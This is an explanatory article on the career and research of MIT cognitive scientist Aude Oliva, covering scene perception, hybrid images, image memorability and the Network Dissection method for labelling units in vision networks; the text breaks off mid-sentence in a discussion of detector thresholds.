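# Aude Oliva: from vision science in Grenoble to the MIT-IBM lab

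## Training in France, posts at MIT and honours

Aude Oliva is a French cognitive scientist and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studies how people recognise places and remember pictures, and how machines can do the same. Her best-known picture is a hybrid image of a face that looks like Albert Einstein from close up and Marilyn Monroe from across the room. Vision researchers also know her for her work on memorability, the probability that viewers will recognise an image when they see it again. They also know her for Network Dissection, a 2017 method that labels the parts of an image-recognising neural network with visual concepts.

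She holds three posts. She co-directs the joint lab of MIT and IBM with David Cox of IBM Research, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Who we are* page. The lab, founded in 2017 as the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, took its current name in April 2026, and StorageReview's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab Expands Scope to Quantum, AI and Algorithms* reported that both directors would stay on. She has been director of strategic industry engagement in MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing since October 2021, according to TEDxMIT's *Aude Oliva*. She is also a senior research scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). She leads a group there on computational perception and cognition, according to a 2025 biography, Rising Stars in EECS's *Aude Oliva*.

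### Grenoble and the thesis

Oliva took the French baccalaureate, the school-leaving examination, in physics and mathematics, then earned a bachelor's degree in psychology with a minor in philosophy. According to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Aude Oliva*, she then earned a master's degree in experimental psychology from the Université Grenoble Alpes and another in cognitive science from the Institut National Polytechnique de Grenoble, an engineering institution. She stayed at the Institut for her doctorate, which she completed in 1995 under Jeanny Hérault.

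The thesis has a long title: *Perception de scènes : traitement fréquentiel du signal visuel : aspects psychophysiques et neurophysiologiques*. In English that is roughly "Scene perception: frequency-based processing of the visual signal: psychophysical and neurophysiological aspects". The frequency in question is spatial frequency, which is how finely brightness varies across an image. The simplest case is a pattern of soft-edged stripes. If x is the position along a line that crosses the stripes, in degrees of visual angle, the brightness at x is

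L(x) = L₀ [1 + c sin(2πfx)]

where L₀ is the average brightness, c the contrast and f the spatial frequency in cycles per degree. One degree is about the width of a fingertip at arm's length. At f = 1 each degree holds one light stripe and one dark stripe, and at f = 10 it holds ten of each.

Fourier analysis can express any image as a sum of striped patterns with many frequencies and orientations. A computer can therefore separate a photograph into these patterns and rebuild it from only some of them. The low frequencies of a street scene give a blur, perhaps a pale wedge of sky between two dark masses. The high frequencies give something closer to a pencil drawing, with window frames, kerbs and leaves. Dividing images this way has a biological basis, which explains the "neurophysiological" in the title: many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals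 from the eyes, respond best to particular spatial frequencies. "Psychophysical" refers to experiments that vary a stimulus precisely and record what people perceive.

In her early papers, Oliva and the psychologist Philippe Schyns studied which of these frequencies people use to tell a street from a beach. In *Mandatory scale perception promotes flexible scene categorizations*, Oliva and Schyns (1995) argued that viewers take in both coarse and fine scales and use them flexibly to categorise a scene. The conference paper lists the address of Oliva's Grenoble laboratory.

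### The years before MIT, and Antonio Torralba

In a speaker's biography for a Microsoft talk, *Understanding visual scenes in 200 msec*, Oliva listed the research and teaching positions she held after her doctorate, in Glasgow, Kyoto and Grenoble and at Harvard Medical School and Michigan State University. She gave no dates, and the positions may not be in chronological order. In *Coarse blobs or fine edges?* (1997), Oliva and Schyns both gave the University of Glasgow's psychology department as their address. Neurotree, an online database of researchers and their grants, lists her at Michigan State in 2003 with a small federal grant. Her project was to work out how much image information a person takes in during one glance at a photograph, by measuring what pairs of scenes from the same category have in common.

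At some point in these years Oliva began working with Antonio Torralba, her most frequent collaborator in the research described below. Torralba, a telecommunications engineer from Mallorca, went to Grenoble in the last year of his Barcelona degree and stayed for a doctorate on vision and on circuits modelled after nerve cells, which he finished in 2000. His supervisor was Hérault, who also supervised Oliva. In his speech accepting an honorary doctorate, which appears in the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Acte d'investidura del Dr. Antonio Torralba com a doctor honoris causa* (2022), Torralba dated the collaboration to the time of his thesis, so it began between about 1994 and 2000. He did not say where, but Grenoble is by far the most likely place, since he was a student there throughout and Oliva took her doctorate there and, by her own account, later held a post in the city.

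Torralba also said that he and Oliva were reacting against the popular recognition systems of the 1990s, which cut an image into thousands of fragments and ran a detector, usually for faces, on each one. Such a system could find a face without identifying whether the picture showed a kitchen or a football ground. He and Oliva wanted a description of the whole image that did not begin with its objects, and they published one in 2001. By then Torralba had moved to the United States. MIT CSAIL's *Antonio Torralba* lists his postdoctoral training at MIT from 2000 to 2005, partly in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, so he was already there when Oliva arrived.

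### Professor, then research scientist

Oliva joined that department as an assistant professor in July 2004 and led the Computational Visual Cognition Laboratory. From 2006 to 2011, a US National Science Foundation grant funded a study of how people get the gist of a scene in a single glance, for example that it is a street or a beach. According to the abstract in Neurotree, this takes them a twentieth of a second, however many objects the scene contains. Oliva proposed to explain this speed by global features of the layout, such as the volume, perspective and clutter of the space, and to have machines use the same features.

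She was an associate professor by November 2011, when MIT News reported that she was joining CSAIL's computer vision group. She joined partly because she could bring knowledge of perception, cognition and neuroscience to people who knew computer vision and graphics, which she described as "like getting the best of all worlds". She also hoped the laboratory's computer scientists would help with the very large data sets that brain imaging produces. TEDxMIT and the Guggenheim Foundation's *Aude Oliva* both date the move to 2012, probably because the news came out a few weeks before the appointment took effect.

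Oliva was a professor in Brain and Cognitive Sciences at MIT from 2004 until some point between late 2011 and early 2014. She then moved to MIT's research staff, which has ranks separate from its professorships. In early 2014, an MIT release that ran as R&D World's *Expanding our view of vision* gave her title as principal research scientist, and she has since risen to senior research scientist. Some online biographies still call her a professor at CSAIL, but recent MIT profiles do not give her that title.

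### Object recognition, millisecond by millisecond

In the 2011 interview Oliva said she would turn to brain imaging, though her thesis title suggests she had long been interested in it. The resulting study was *Resolving human object recognition in space and time* (Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva, 2014). Radoslaw Cichy was a postdoctoral researcher at CSAIL, and Dimitrios Pantazis ran a new brain-recording laboratory at MIT's McGovern Institute.

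They wanted to get around a limitation of the instruments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can locate brain activity to within millimetres, but it follows blood flow, which responds slowly. The review *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* gives two seconds as a typical resolution, and a person recognises an object in a small fraction of that time. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the magnetic fields of active nerve cells through sensors in a helmet, 306 of them in the MIT machine. According to the McGovern Institute's *MEG matters* (2014), these fields are a billion times weaker than the Earth's. MEG tracks brain activity to the millisecond but is poor at showing where it comes from.

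Sixteen people looked at 92 pictures of faces, bodies, and natural and artificial objects, first in the MEG helmet and later in the fMRI scanner. In the MEG sessions, each picture appeared for half a second, and the viewers watched for an occasional paper clip, which kept them attentive. For every millisecond and each of the 4,186 pairs of pictures, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns. It used the 306 sensor readings to tell which of the two pictures a person was seeing. The accuracies for each millisecond form a 92-by-92 table, where a high number means that the brain's responses to the two pictures differed clearly at that moment.

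The fMRI recordings yield a table of the same shape for any chosen region. The researchers correlated the activity patterns for each pair of pictures and entered one minus the correlation, so a high number again means a clear difference. They made one table for the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain, and one for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is further forward and important for recognising objects. They then compared each region's table with the MEG table for every millisecond. When the MEG table resembles V1's, V1 presumably dominates the signal.

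| Event | Time after the picture appears |
|---|---|
| Classifier first tells pictures apart better than chance | 48 ms |
| Individual pictures most distinct | 102 ms |
| Natural and artificial objects most distinct | 122 ms |
| Faces and bodies most distinct | 136 ms |
| Animate and inanimate things most distinct | 157 ms |
| MEG signal most like V1 | 101 ms |
| MEG signal most like IT | 132 ms |

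So the brain tells one picture from another before it sorts them most clearly into kinds, and the resemblance to V1 peaks about 30 milliseconds before the resemblance to IT. This order is more certain than some of the timings. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the V1 peak runs from 84 to 109 milliseconds, but the one for IT runs from 129 to 290 because that curve stays high for a long time after rising. Cichy et al. also compared the MEG tables with recordings from single cells in the IT cortex of monkeys that had seen the same 92 pictures, and that match peaked at 141 milliseconds.

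In *What's there, distinctly, when and where?*, a commentary in the same journal, Mur and Kriegeskorte (2014) called the approach clever and likely to be useful in many areas. They also identified its weak point, which is that it treats each region as having a single, fixed pattern of similarities. If V1 separated pictures by their edges at 100 milliseconds and by something else at 300, because of signals sent back from higher areas, fMRI would be too slow to detect the change and would blend the two patterns into one table. Cichy et al. conceded a related point, that they could not tell the early phase of a region's response from the late phase.

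In their commentary, Mur and Kriegeskorte stressed that the V1 pattern fades quickly while the picture is still on the screen. In the paper, Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva stressed that some of it lasts, because a classifier trained on the signal at about 100 milliseconds still worked on signals from 200 to 1,000 milliseconds, and those later signals also matched V1. Both can be true if a strong early response leaves a weak trace.

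Later work with the method has found the same back-to-front sequence. *Reliability and Generalizability of Similarity-Based Fusion of MEG and fMRI Data* puts activity in the first visual areas at around 80 milliseconds and in regions further forward at 110 to 170. But the 2014 study used pictures of single objects, so it leaves open how the brain handles whole scenes, which Oliva had studied since Grenoble.

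Any system that responds to the 92 pictures, not just a brain, yields a table of this kind. One such system is a convolutional neural network, a type of program that became dominant in computer vision after 2012 and consists of layers of filters. A filter in the first layer is a small grid of numbers, or weights, perhaps three by three for each colour channel. The program lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, adds up the products and usually sets a negative total to zero. It repeats this with the same weights at every position, producing a map of where in the image the filter responds. The next layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over a great many labelled examples until the network's answers improve.

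A single filter in a layer is a unit or, more loosely, an artificial neuron. Units in the first layer often come to respond to stripes of a particular orientation and spatial frequency, much as cells in V1 do. Oliva and her colleagues later compared such a network with MEG recordings and found that the order of its layers corresponded to the order in which patterns appeared in the brain.

### Honours

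Oliva's awards come from both sides of her work. The years and fields below are those in the TEDxMIT biography.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Stated field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | CAREER award | National Science Foundation | Computational neuroscience |
| 2014 | Guggenheim Fellowship | John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation | Computer science |
| 2016 | Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship | US Department of Defense | Cognitive neuroscience |
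| No year given | Elected Fellow | Association for Psychological Science | None given |

The CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, paid for the five-year study of gist. Her election by the psychologists probably dates from 2014 or before, since it appears in her Guggenheim Foundation profile, which still lists her as a principal research scientist. She is also an Osher Fellow of the Exploratorium, the science museum in San Francisco.

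Oliva's 2025 Rising Stars in EECS biography lists the same three awards, from 2006, 2014 and 2016. The newest honour in the partnership is Torralba's election as a 2025 fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists (Halpern, 2026, *Antonio Torralba, three MIT alumni named 2025 ACM fellows*).

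## What people see first and what they remember

Oliva argues that the overall layout of a place is often enough for people to recognise it, and that a viewer can recognise a highway before identifying anything on it. When she began her career, many theories of vision held that the visual system finds edges, joins them into objects and infers the place from the objects, for example a highway from cars, road signs and lamps.

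### Coarse blobs and fine edges

Schyns and Oliva (1994), in *From Blobs to Boundary Edges*, tested which information in an image people use first. They made hybrid pictures that combined, for example, the blurred shapes (low spatial frequencies) of a city with the outlines (high frequencies) of a highway. Viewers saw a hybrid for 30 or 150 milliseconds, then judged whether an ordinary photograph matched it. After 30 milliseconds they were more accurate when the photograph matched the blurred scene, and after 150 when it matched the outlined one. According to *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures*, they also did well when the first picture contained only blur or only outlines. People could therefore use fine detail even in the shorter exposure, but tended not to when a blurred scene competed with it. Schyns and Oliva proposed that the coarse layout calls up a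 stored idea of a kind of place, which the details then refine or refute.

Three years later Oliva and Schyns found that the order is not fixed. In the first experiment of their 1997 paper, they showed 15 volunteers a hybrid for 30 milliseconds, then a masking pattern, then an ordinary photograph to name as fast as they could. Volunteers named the photograph faster when it matched either scene in the hybrid, by 25 milliseconds for the blurred scene and 47 for the outlined one. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

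Next they tried to steer people towards one scale. Twelve people first saw six pictures with a recognisable scene in the low frequencies and meaningless texture in the high ones, and another twelve first saw the reverse. Without being told, both groups then saw true hybrids, each for 135 milliseconds. The first group named the blurred scene 73 per cent of the time, and the second named the outlined scene 72 per cent of the time. All but one of the 24 said afterwards that they had seen only one scene in each picture. Several said it had looked noisy, as if seen through a dirty window.

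In a third experiment, the overlooked scene still affected how quickly people responded. Those who had just named the blurred half of a hybrid named the next picture 29 milliseconds faster if it showed the scene they had missed.

The 1994 result therefore describes a preference that a task can override. Oliva and Schyns called the 1997 experiment an existence proof, which is fair, since a laboratory experiment with six specially made pictures cannot show how often people switch scales in ordinary life. Oliva still held a qualified view in 2012, when she and Brady wrote that the coarse-to-fine order is "not inflexible" and that the task can determine which frequencies come first.

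### How Einstein becomes Monroe

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, turned the laboratory stimulus into a recipe that anyone with image-editing software can follow. For the Einstein picture, start with two portraits of the same size and line up the eyes, noses and mouths. Blur Monroe heavily, which removes her high frequencies. Then blur a copy of Einstein and subtract it from the original Einstein, pixel by pixel, which leaves only his wrinkles, hairs and outlines. Add the two results together. In terms of frequencies, the hybrid H is

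H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

where I₁ and I₂ are the Fourier transforms of Monroe and Einstein. G₁ and G₂ are blurring filters, which keep the lowest frequencies whole and fade out the higher ones. The maker chooses a cut-off for each filter, the frequency at which it lets through half the amplitude. In one example from the paper the cut-offs are 16 cycles per image for the blurred picture and 48 for the sharp one, counted across the picture's width. The gap between them matters, because filters that overlap too much give a face that looks ambiguous from close up.

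Cycles per image stay the same wherever the viewer stands, but the eye's sensitivity depends on cycles per degree. Suppose the print is 20 centimetres wide. From half a metre away it spans about 23 degrees, so Monroe's blur lies mostly below 0.7 cycles per degree and Einstein's lines begin at about 2. People see contrast best at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree, so Einstein is easier to see. From five metres the print spans only 2.3 degrees, and every frequency is ten times higher. Einstein's lines now begin at 21 cycles per degree, where the eye needs far more contrast, while much of Monroe's face falls in the range people see best. Squinting also makes Monroe easier to see, because it blurs away Einstein's lines.

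Monroe's blurred image is still there from close up, so the optics do not fully explain why she is so hard to find. Oliva and colleagues attribute this to perceptual grouping. Viewers group the sharp lines into a face and take the leftover blur for shadow or noise, provided that the features of the two faces coincide. Symmetrical or repetitive patterns work poorly as the blurred image because they stay visible at any distance. Oliva and colleagues also hid fine lettering in a coarse, text-like texture, so that it can be read only from within about a metre.

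In *Albert Einstein Never Looked Prettier*, Marcott showed MIT's alumni the Einstein picture and told them to take a few steps back. This effect differs from the one from 1994, though the two are easy to confuse. Stepping back changes which frequencies the eye can resolve, whereas in the experiments the viewer stayed in place and the exposure time or the task changed.

### The spatial envelope

The experiments with hybrids suggested that people could recognize a scene from its blurred layout alone. In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, Oliva and Torralba (2001) tested whether a machine could do the same by building a program that classifies scenes without detecting objects.

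The researchers began by asking 17 people to sort 81 pictures into groups by overall structure, ignoring objects and types of place. Most sorted by openness (83 per cent) and naturalness (77 per cent), while only 29 per cent used symmetry. From these answers they settled on five properties, which together make up the spatial envelope. The last column of the table gives the program's accuracy when it sorted new pictures into two groups, such as open and closed.

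| Property | What it describes | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Natural landscape or man-made place | 93.5% |
| Openness | A visible horizon and few enclosing surfaces | 96.5% natural, 96% man-made |
| Roughness | Fine or coarse texture, linked to the size of the elements | 94% natural, 92% man-made |
| Expansion | Parallel lines that converge with distance (man-made only) | 94% |
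| Ruggedness | Ground that departs from a flat horizon (natural only) | 91% |

The program works on grey photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. It first computes the energy at each spatial frequency and orientation in an eight-by-eight grid of overlapping windows. The energy measures how much fine or coarse structure there is and which way it runs. It doesn't give the exact positions of edges, but the windows show roughly where the structure is. A horizon adds energy from horizontal edges near the middle of the picture, buildings add horizontal and vertical edges, and mountains add diagonal ones. The balance of fine and coarse structure indicates roughness.

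This produces far too many numbers to work with, so the program uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns of variation in a data set. It then describes each picture by its amounts of about 30 such patterns, w₁ to w₃₀. To learn openness in natural scenes, for instance, it needs 500 photographs that the researchers have put in order from wide coast to dense forest. Linear regression finds the weights d that best reproduce this order, and the openness of a new picture is then

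s = d₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₀d₃₀

Other sets of weights give the other properties. When four people ranked pictures by the same properties, the program's rankings matched theirs almost as closely as the people's rankings matched each other.

Finally, the program uses the properties as coordinates to place a new picture among labelled ones, and gives it the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Oliva and Torralba reported an average accuracy of 89 per cent, and 86 per cent without the windows. Both figures are averages over two tests with four options each, so guessing would score 25 per cent. One test was between coasts, open countryside, forests and mountains, and the other between highways, streets, close-up city views and tall buildings. The program most often confused coast and countryside.

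The test was also easier than recognizing places in everyday life, because all the places were outdoors and the pictures were typical examples on which at least three of four judges had agreed. Even so, the result shows that the layout of many outdoor scenes carries enough information to name them, though not that people name them that way.

The model predicts that people should tell natural scenes from man-made ones before they tell a forest from a mountain. In an older theory of categories, people recognize the middle level, such as "forest" or "street", first. Loschky and Larson (2010) flashed scenes and masked them after varying delays. At the short delays, viewers were better at the natural or man-made distinction, as the model predicts.

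### Layout against objects

Greene and Oliva ran four experiments as a more direct test in *Recognition of natural scenes from global properties* (2009). The first produced rankings of scenes on properties of the whole space, such as its depth and how easily a person could move through it. In the second, viewers had to categorise scenes quickly, and their false alarms and reaction times depended strongly on how closely a scene resembled the target category in these properties. In the third, a classifier given only the rankings was indistinguishable from people in its accuracy and false alarms. In the fourth, two models that used the objects in each scene matched the human pattern less well.

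This is good evidence that layout predicts people's mistakes, but weaker evidence that people compute layout first. Someone judging how easy a place is to walk through has probably already recognised the place and its obstacles, so the rankings may contain some information about objects. The last comparison also depends on how good the two object models were.

Greene and Oliva's *The Briefest of Glances* (2009) measured how long viewers needed to reach 75 per cent correct on different tasks. The times ranged from 19 to 67 milliseconds, averaging 34 for properties of the whole scene and 50 for categories such as forest. This fits the view that layout comes first, but the study counted naturalness as a layout property, and it could equally be a category. Openness, which is clearly about layout, took 47 milliseconds, only slightly less than the average category.

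The strongest timing evidence on the other side comes from eye movements, which can reveal a decision sooner than a key press. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012) used a task in which viewers chose between pictures by moving their eyes. They could detect animals before they could tell scene categories apart, and the background began to influence their responses to animals only at about 160 milliseconds. If people always had the layout first, the background should have influenced those responses earlier. But the result may not extend to chairs or cars, since animals, like faces, may be a special case. The paper also includes the caveat that detecting an object sooner does not make it a necessary step towards recognising the scene.

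Other experiments suggest that the two kinds of recognition happen in parallel. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* reviews work by Davenport and Potter, who found that people recognise an object better against a fitting background and a background better with a fitting object. This is compatible with Oliva and Greene's proposal, in which the layout route works alongside object recognition rather than replacing it.

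A third possibility is that people recognise a scene by its function, meaning what someone could do there. This overlaps with Greene and Oliva's account, since ease of movement concerns a place's function as much as its shape. In *Actions at a glance* (2025), viewers described briefly shown pictures in their own words, and half the descriptions were correct at 61 milliseconds for the action, 68 for objects and 84 for the scene. That order is hard to explain if people always recognise the scene first. But an action shown in a picture is not the same as the function of a place, and a scene may be harder to name than to recognise.

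*The time-course of real-world scene perception* (2022) describes the strict version of the layout theory as a chain in which simple image statistics give the three-dimensional layout, and the layout gives the category. Brain recordings fit this chain poorly. In *Spatiotemporal cortical dynamics for visual scene processing as revealed by EEG decoding* (2023), a network classified scenes from electrical signals recorded at the scalp. Signals at the back of the head from about 80 milliseconds helped it identify both category and openness, while naturalness and roughness depended mainly on signals at about 92 milliseconds. If category were derived only from layout, it should not appear this early. The network's success does not prove that the brain uses the same information, but the simplest reading of all this evidence is that layout is one fast route among several to a scene's identity.

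### Which pictures people remember

Oliva's second position concerns what people remember after a glance at a picture. People have different lives and interests, so it seems natural that they would remember different pictures. *What makes an image memorable?* (Isola, Xiao and colleagues, 2011) measured how far they agree.

They built an online game and paid 665 people to play it. Photographs appeared for one second each, with a gap of 1.4 seconds, and players pressed the space bar when they saw one for the second time. The game mixed 2,222 target pictures with 8,220 fillers, and each target came back after about 100 other images, or four minutes. On average, 78 people scored each target. Players caught 67.5 per cent of the repeats and wrongly reported a repeat for 10.7 per cent of new pictures.

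The researchers then split the players at random into two halves and ranked the target pictures by each half's scores. Over 25 splits, the average rank correlation was 0.75, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The 100 pictures one half remembered best had an average score of 85 per cent in the other half.

The groups agree strongly, but a picture's score predicts much less about any one person's response. With a hit rate of 0.675, the variance of a single response, hit or miss, is 0.675 × 0.325, or about 0.22. The pictures' scores have a standard deviation of 0.136 and so a variance of 0.018, of which about 0.003 is sampling noise. From these published figures, I roughly estimate that the picture accounts for around 7 per cent of the variation in single responses. The rest comes from differences between players, the surrounding pictures, lapses of attention and chance.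 Averaging over some 39 people in each half cancels most of this other variation, so a modest effect can produce a correlation of 0.75.

Isola and colleagues acknowledged that people remember pictures of friends, family events and trips, but chose to study generic photographs. MIT News reported that the work had "debunked" the belief that visual memory is subjective. That goes too far, because the researchers found a component of memory that strangers share and did not measure the personal one.

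Psychologists have long known that people remember things that stand out from their surroundings, so the researchers shuffled the order for each player to average out this effect of context. In a longer paper, *What Makes a Photograph Memorable?* (2014), Isola, Xiao and colleagues also checked whether pictures with rare contents had an advantage within the collection, and found almost none. They conceded that testing subtler effects of context would require other collections.

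The ranking stays fairly stable over time. People saw repeats after about 15, 100 or 1,000 images, with the longest delay lasting about 40 minutes. The rankings at different delays correlated at 0.57 to 0.68, even though each score was based on only about 25 responses.

People are poor judges of which pictures they will remember. Isola and colleagues asked 30 people whether each picture was memorable, and another 30 whether they would recognise it later in the day. The two sets of answers agreed well (0.76) but did not predict the results of the game. For *Understanding the intrinsic memorability of images*, Isola, Parikh and colleagues (2011) also had ten people rate the beauty of each of the 2,222 target pictures, and Oliva told MIT News that beauty and memorability were not correlated. She suggested that the work could help choose pictures for textbooks and perhaps diagnose memory loss.

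People, interiors and objects on a human scale tended to raise a photograph's predicted memorability score, while wide views and natural scenery lowered it. The open landscapes that the spatial envelope describes well are therefore among the pictures people forget. Colour and brightness had little influence, and the number of objects had almost none.

A program can partly predict how memorable a picture is from the image alone. The best one in the 2011 study combined several general image descriptors and predicted the ranking with a correlation of 0.46. The 20 pictures it rated highest had an average memorability score of 83 per cent, and the 20 it rated lowest averaged 54 per cent. One of the descriptors, GIST, was developed from the spatial envelope and reached 0.38 by itself. When people labelled the objects and the type of scene by hand, the correlation rose only to 0.50.

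Convolutional neural networks did considerably better. In *Understanding and Predicting Image Memorability at a Large Scale*, Khosla, Raju and colleagues (2015) collected scores for 60,000 images and trained a network that reached a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.68 between groups of people. They correctly called this near human consistency, but a machine could exceed 0.68. Both groups' scores contain sampling noise, and a perfect predictor's would not. By the usual statistical reasoning, such a predictor could reach at least the square root of 0.68, or about 0.82, so the network still had a fair amount of room to improve.

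## Whether single units in a network stand for nameable things

A convolutional network like those that predict memorability contains thousands of units, and nobody decides in advance what each one should respond to. Since 2014, Oliva and her co-authors have argued that many units come to respond to things people have words for, such as lamps, grass or stripes. They later built a program to find the words automatically. Researchers still dispute how well the words describe the units.

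### Collecting pictures of places

Testing the idea required many labelled photographs. In 2010 a team that included Oliva and Torralba released SUN, short for Scene UNderstanding. They took 70,000 words for places from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, choosing ones that could complete a phrase such as "I am in a place". After they merged synonyms and separated scenes such as the inside and outside of a church, about 900 kinds of scene remained. SUN supplied more than 100,000 photographs for later research, including 8,220 with every object outlined and named.

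Places, first released in 2014, used the same list of scenes but far more pictures. To build it, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016, *Places*) paired each scene name with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" or "sunny", and searched Google, Bing and Flickr, which gave them about 60 million candidate pictures. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged whether each picture showed the named scene, such as a cliff. The default answer was "no", because the team expected more than half of the search results to be wrong. They mixed 60 pictures with known answers into each batch and kept the batch only if the worker got at least 90 per cent of those right.

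In a second round, the default answer was "yes", and workers rejected another quarter of the pictures. A network then searched the leftover pictures for likely examples of the scarcer scenes, and workers checked the results. The final collection had 10,624,928 pictures of 434 kinds of place. It was also more varied than SUN. When workers picked the most similar pair from a mixed set, they chose a SUN pair half the time and a Places pair 17 per cent of the time.

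### Objects that nobody taught

For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network on 2.4 million pictures from the Places dataset, covering 205 kinds of place. The labels named only the kind of place, such as "bedroom", and never the objects in it, such as "bed". The trained network picked the correct label half the time.

The researchers then looked at what its units responded to. They covered a small patch of a picture, at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much each unit's response changed. From this they worked out how large a region each unit responds to, so they could highlight the part of a picture that activated it. For each unit, paid workers saw the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, with those parts highlighted. They named what the pictures had in common, marked the ones that did not fit, and said whether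 the name referred to a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. The researchers analysed only units for which more than 75 per cent of the pictures fitted the name, which was about 60 per cent of the units in each layer.

In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people, and six to lamps, each to a different kind. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart, but only at 0.54 with how often it appears. A network with the same design, trained to name objects instead of places, had fewer units that detected objects and more that detected parts of objects.

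In another test, the researchers removed pieces of a picture one by one, always taking the piece with the least effect on the network's output, until the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87 per cent of bedroom pictures and the bookcase in 96 per cent of bookshop pictures.

This is a difficulty for the view that scenes can be recognised without objects. The network came to rely heavily on objects even though nothing in its training favoured them over layout. But its task was harder than that of the spatial envelope program, which had to separate four kinds of outdoor scene at a time. Openness helps a lot to distinguish a coast from a forest, but a bedroom and a living room can have the same walls and proportions, in which case the bed is the best clue. The study is good evidence that objects are worth using, especially indoors, but weak evidence about people, who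 may not solve the problem the way a network does. Zhou and colleagues also could not rule out that the network combined objects with other information, since 115 units in that layer did not detect objects.

### How Network Dissection works

Having people name every unit was slow, and newer networks had many more units. *Network Dissection* (2017) automated the job with a five-step method. David Bau and Bolei Zhou were joint first authors, with Aditya Khosla, Oliva and Torralba as co-authors, and Oliva's Vannevar Bush fellowship helped pay for the work.

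1. Assemble labelled pictures. The researchers merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can be "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.
2. Run every picture through the network and record each unit's map of responses.
3. For each unit, find the level that only 0.5 per cent of its responses exceed, counting all positions in all pictures. Enlarge the maps to the size of the pictures and keep only the pixels above that level.
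4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept by the number that are either.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit has 200 active pixels, the collection has 1,000 lamp pixels, and 60 pixels belong to both groups. Together the groups cover 1,140 pixels (200 + 1,000 − 60), so the score is 60/1,140, or 0.053. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although 70 per cent of its active pixels lie outside lamps.

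That is stricter than it looks because the scale is compressed. If 200 pixels are 0.5 per cent of the total, there are 40,000 pixels and lamps cover 2.5 per cent of them. A unit active at random would hit about five lamp pixels and score 0.004. A unit with all 200 active pixels on lamps would score only 0.2. So 0.053 is about twelve times the chance level and about a quarter of the maximum. Bau and colleagues also reported that moving the threshold changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked.

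The early layers mostly had detectors for colours and textures, and the later layers had more detectors for objects and parts. Networks trained on places had more detectors than those trained on objects. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

### Two tests of the labels

The researchers first tested whether people accept the automatic labels. They used a network trained on places, whose units people had already described in the earlier study. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account, reports that raters saw highlighted patches from the pictures that most activated a unit, along with a word or short phrase, and voted on whether the label described most of the patches. The raters did not know whether a person or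 the program had written the label.

| Convolutional layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71 per cent applies only to the 194 units that people could describe. If the automatic labels are wrong for all the other units, they are correct for about 54 per cent of the layer.

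The second test was about whether single units are special. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random mixtures of units were as meaningful as single units. If so, naming units would be a little like naming constellations, whose groupings come from the observer.

At each position in a picture, the last convolutional layer gives 256 numbers, one per unit. They can be treated as a point in a space with 256 axes. Rotating the axes replaces every unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. With only two units, a for lamps and b for grass, a turn of 45 degrees gives

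a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (b − a)/√2

The new unit a′ responds to both lamps and grass, so it matches neither very well. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it before doing anything else. The network's answers and accuracy therefore stay the same.

After a random rotation, the layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If every direction in the space were equally meaningful, the rotated units would have matched about as many concepts as the originals, so the result counts strongly against Szegedy's view, at least for this layer of this network. It also shows that a network can be just as accurate with units that are much harder to name.

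But random directions are a weak comparison, because a deliberate search might find directions that match concepts better than any single unit does. The method also keeps only the best label for each unit, so a unit labeled as a lamp detector may also respond to several other things.

### How well the names fit

Bau and colleagues conceded that the method depends on the labels in Broden. A unit that responds to something without a label gets a low score or the closest available label. People described one unit as "horizontal lines", for example, but the method labeled it "crosswalk".

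Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, made the more basic objection that a detector should respond to most examples of its object and to little else. They mainly tested a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that was trained on objects. Using 721,536 pictures that the network had classified correctly, they examined one unit that seemed to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, which makes it an excellent detector by the 2014 study's standard of only 75 per cent. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs produced no response.

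Gale and colleagues then looked for the fairest threshold, the one that maximises

informedness = hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1

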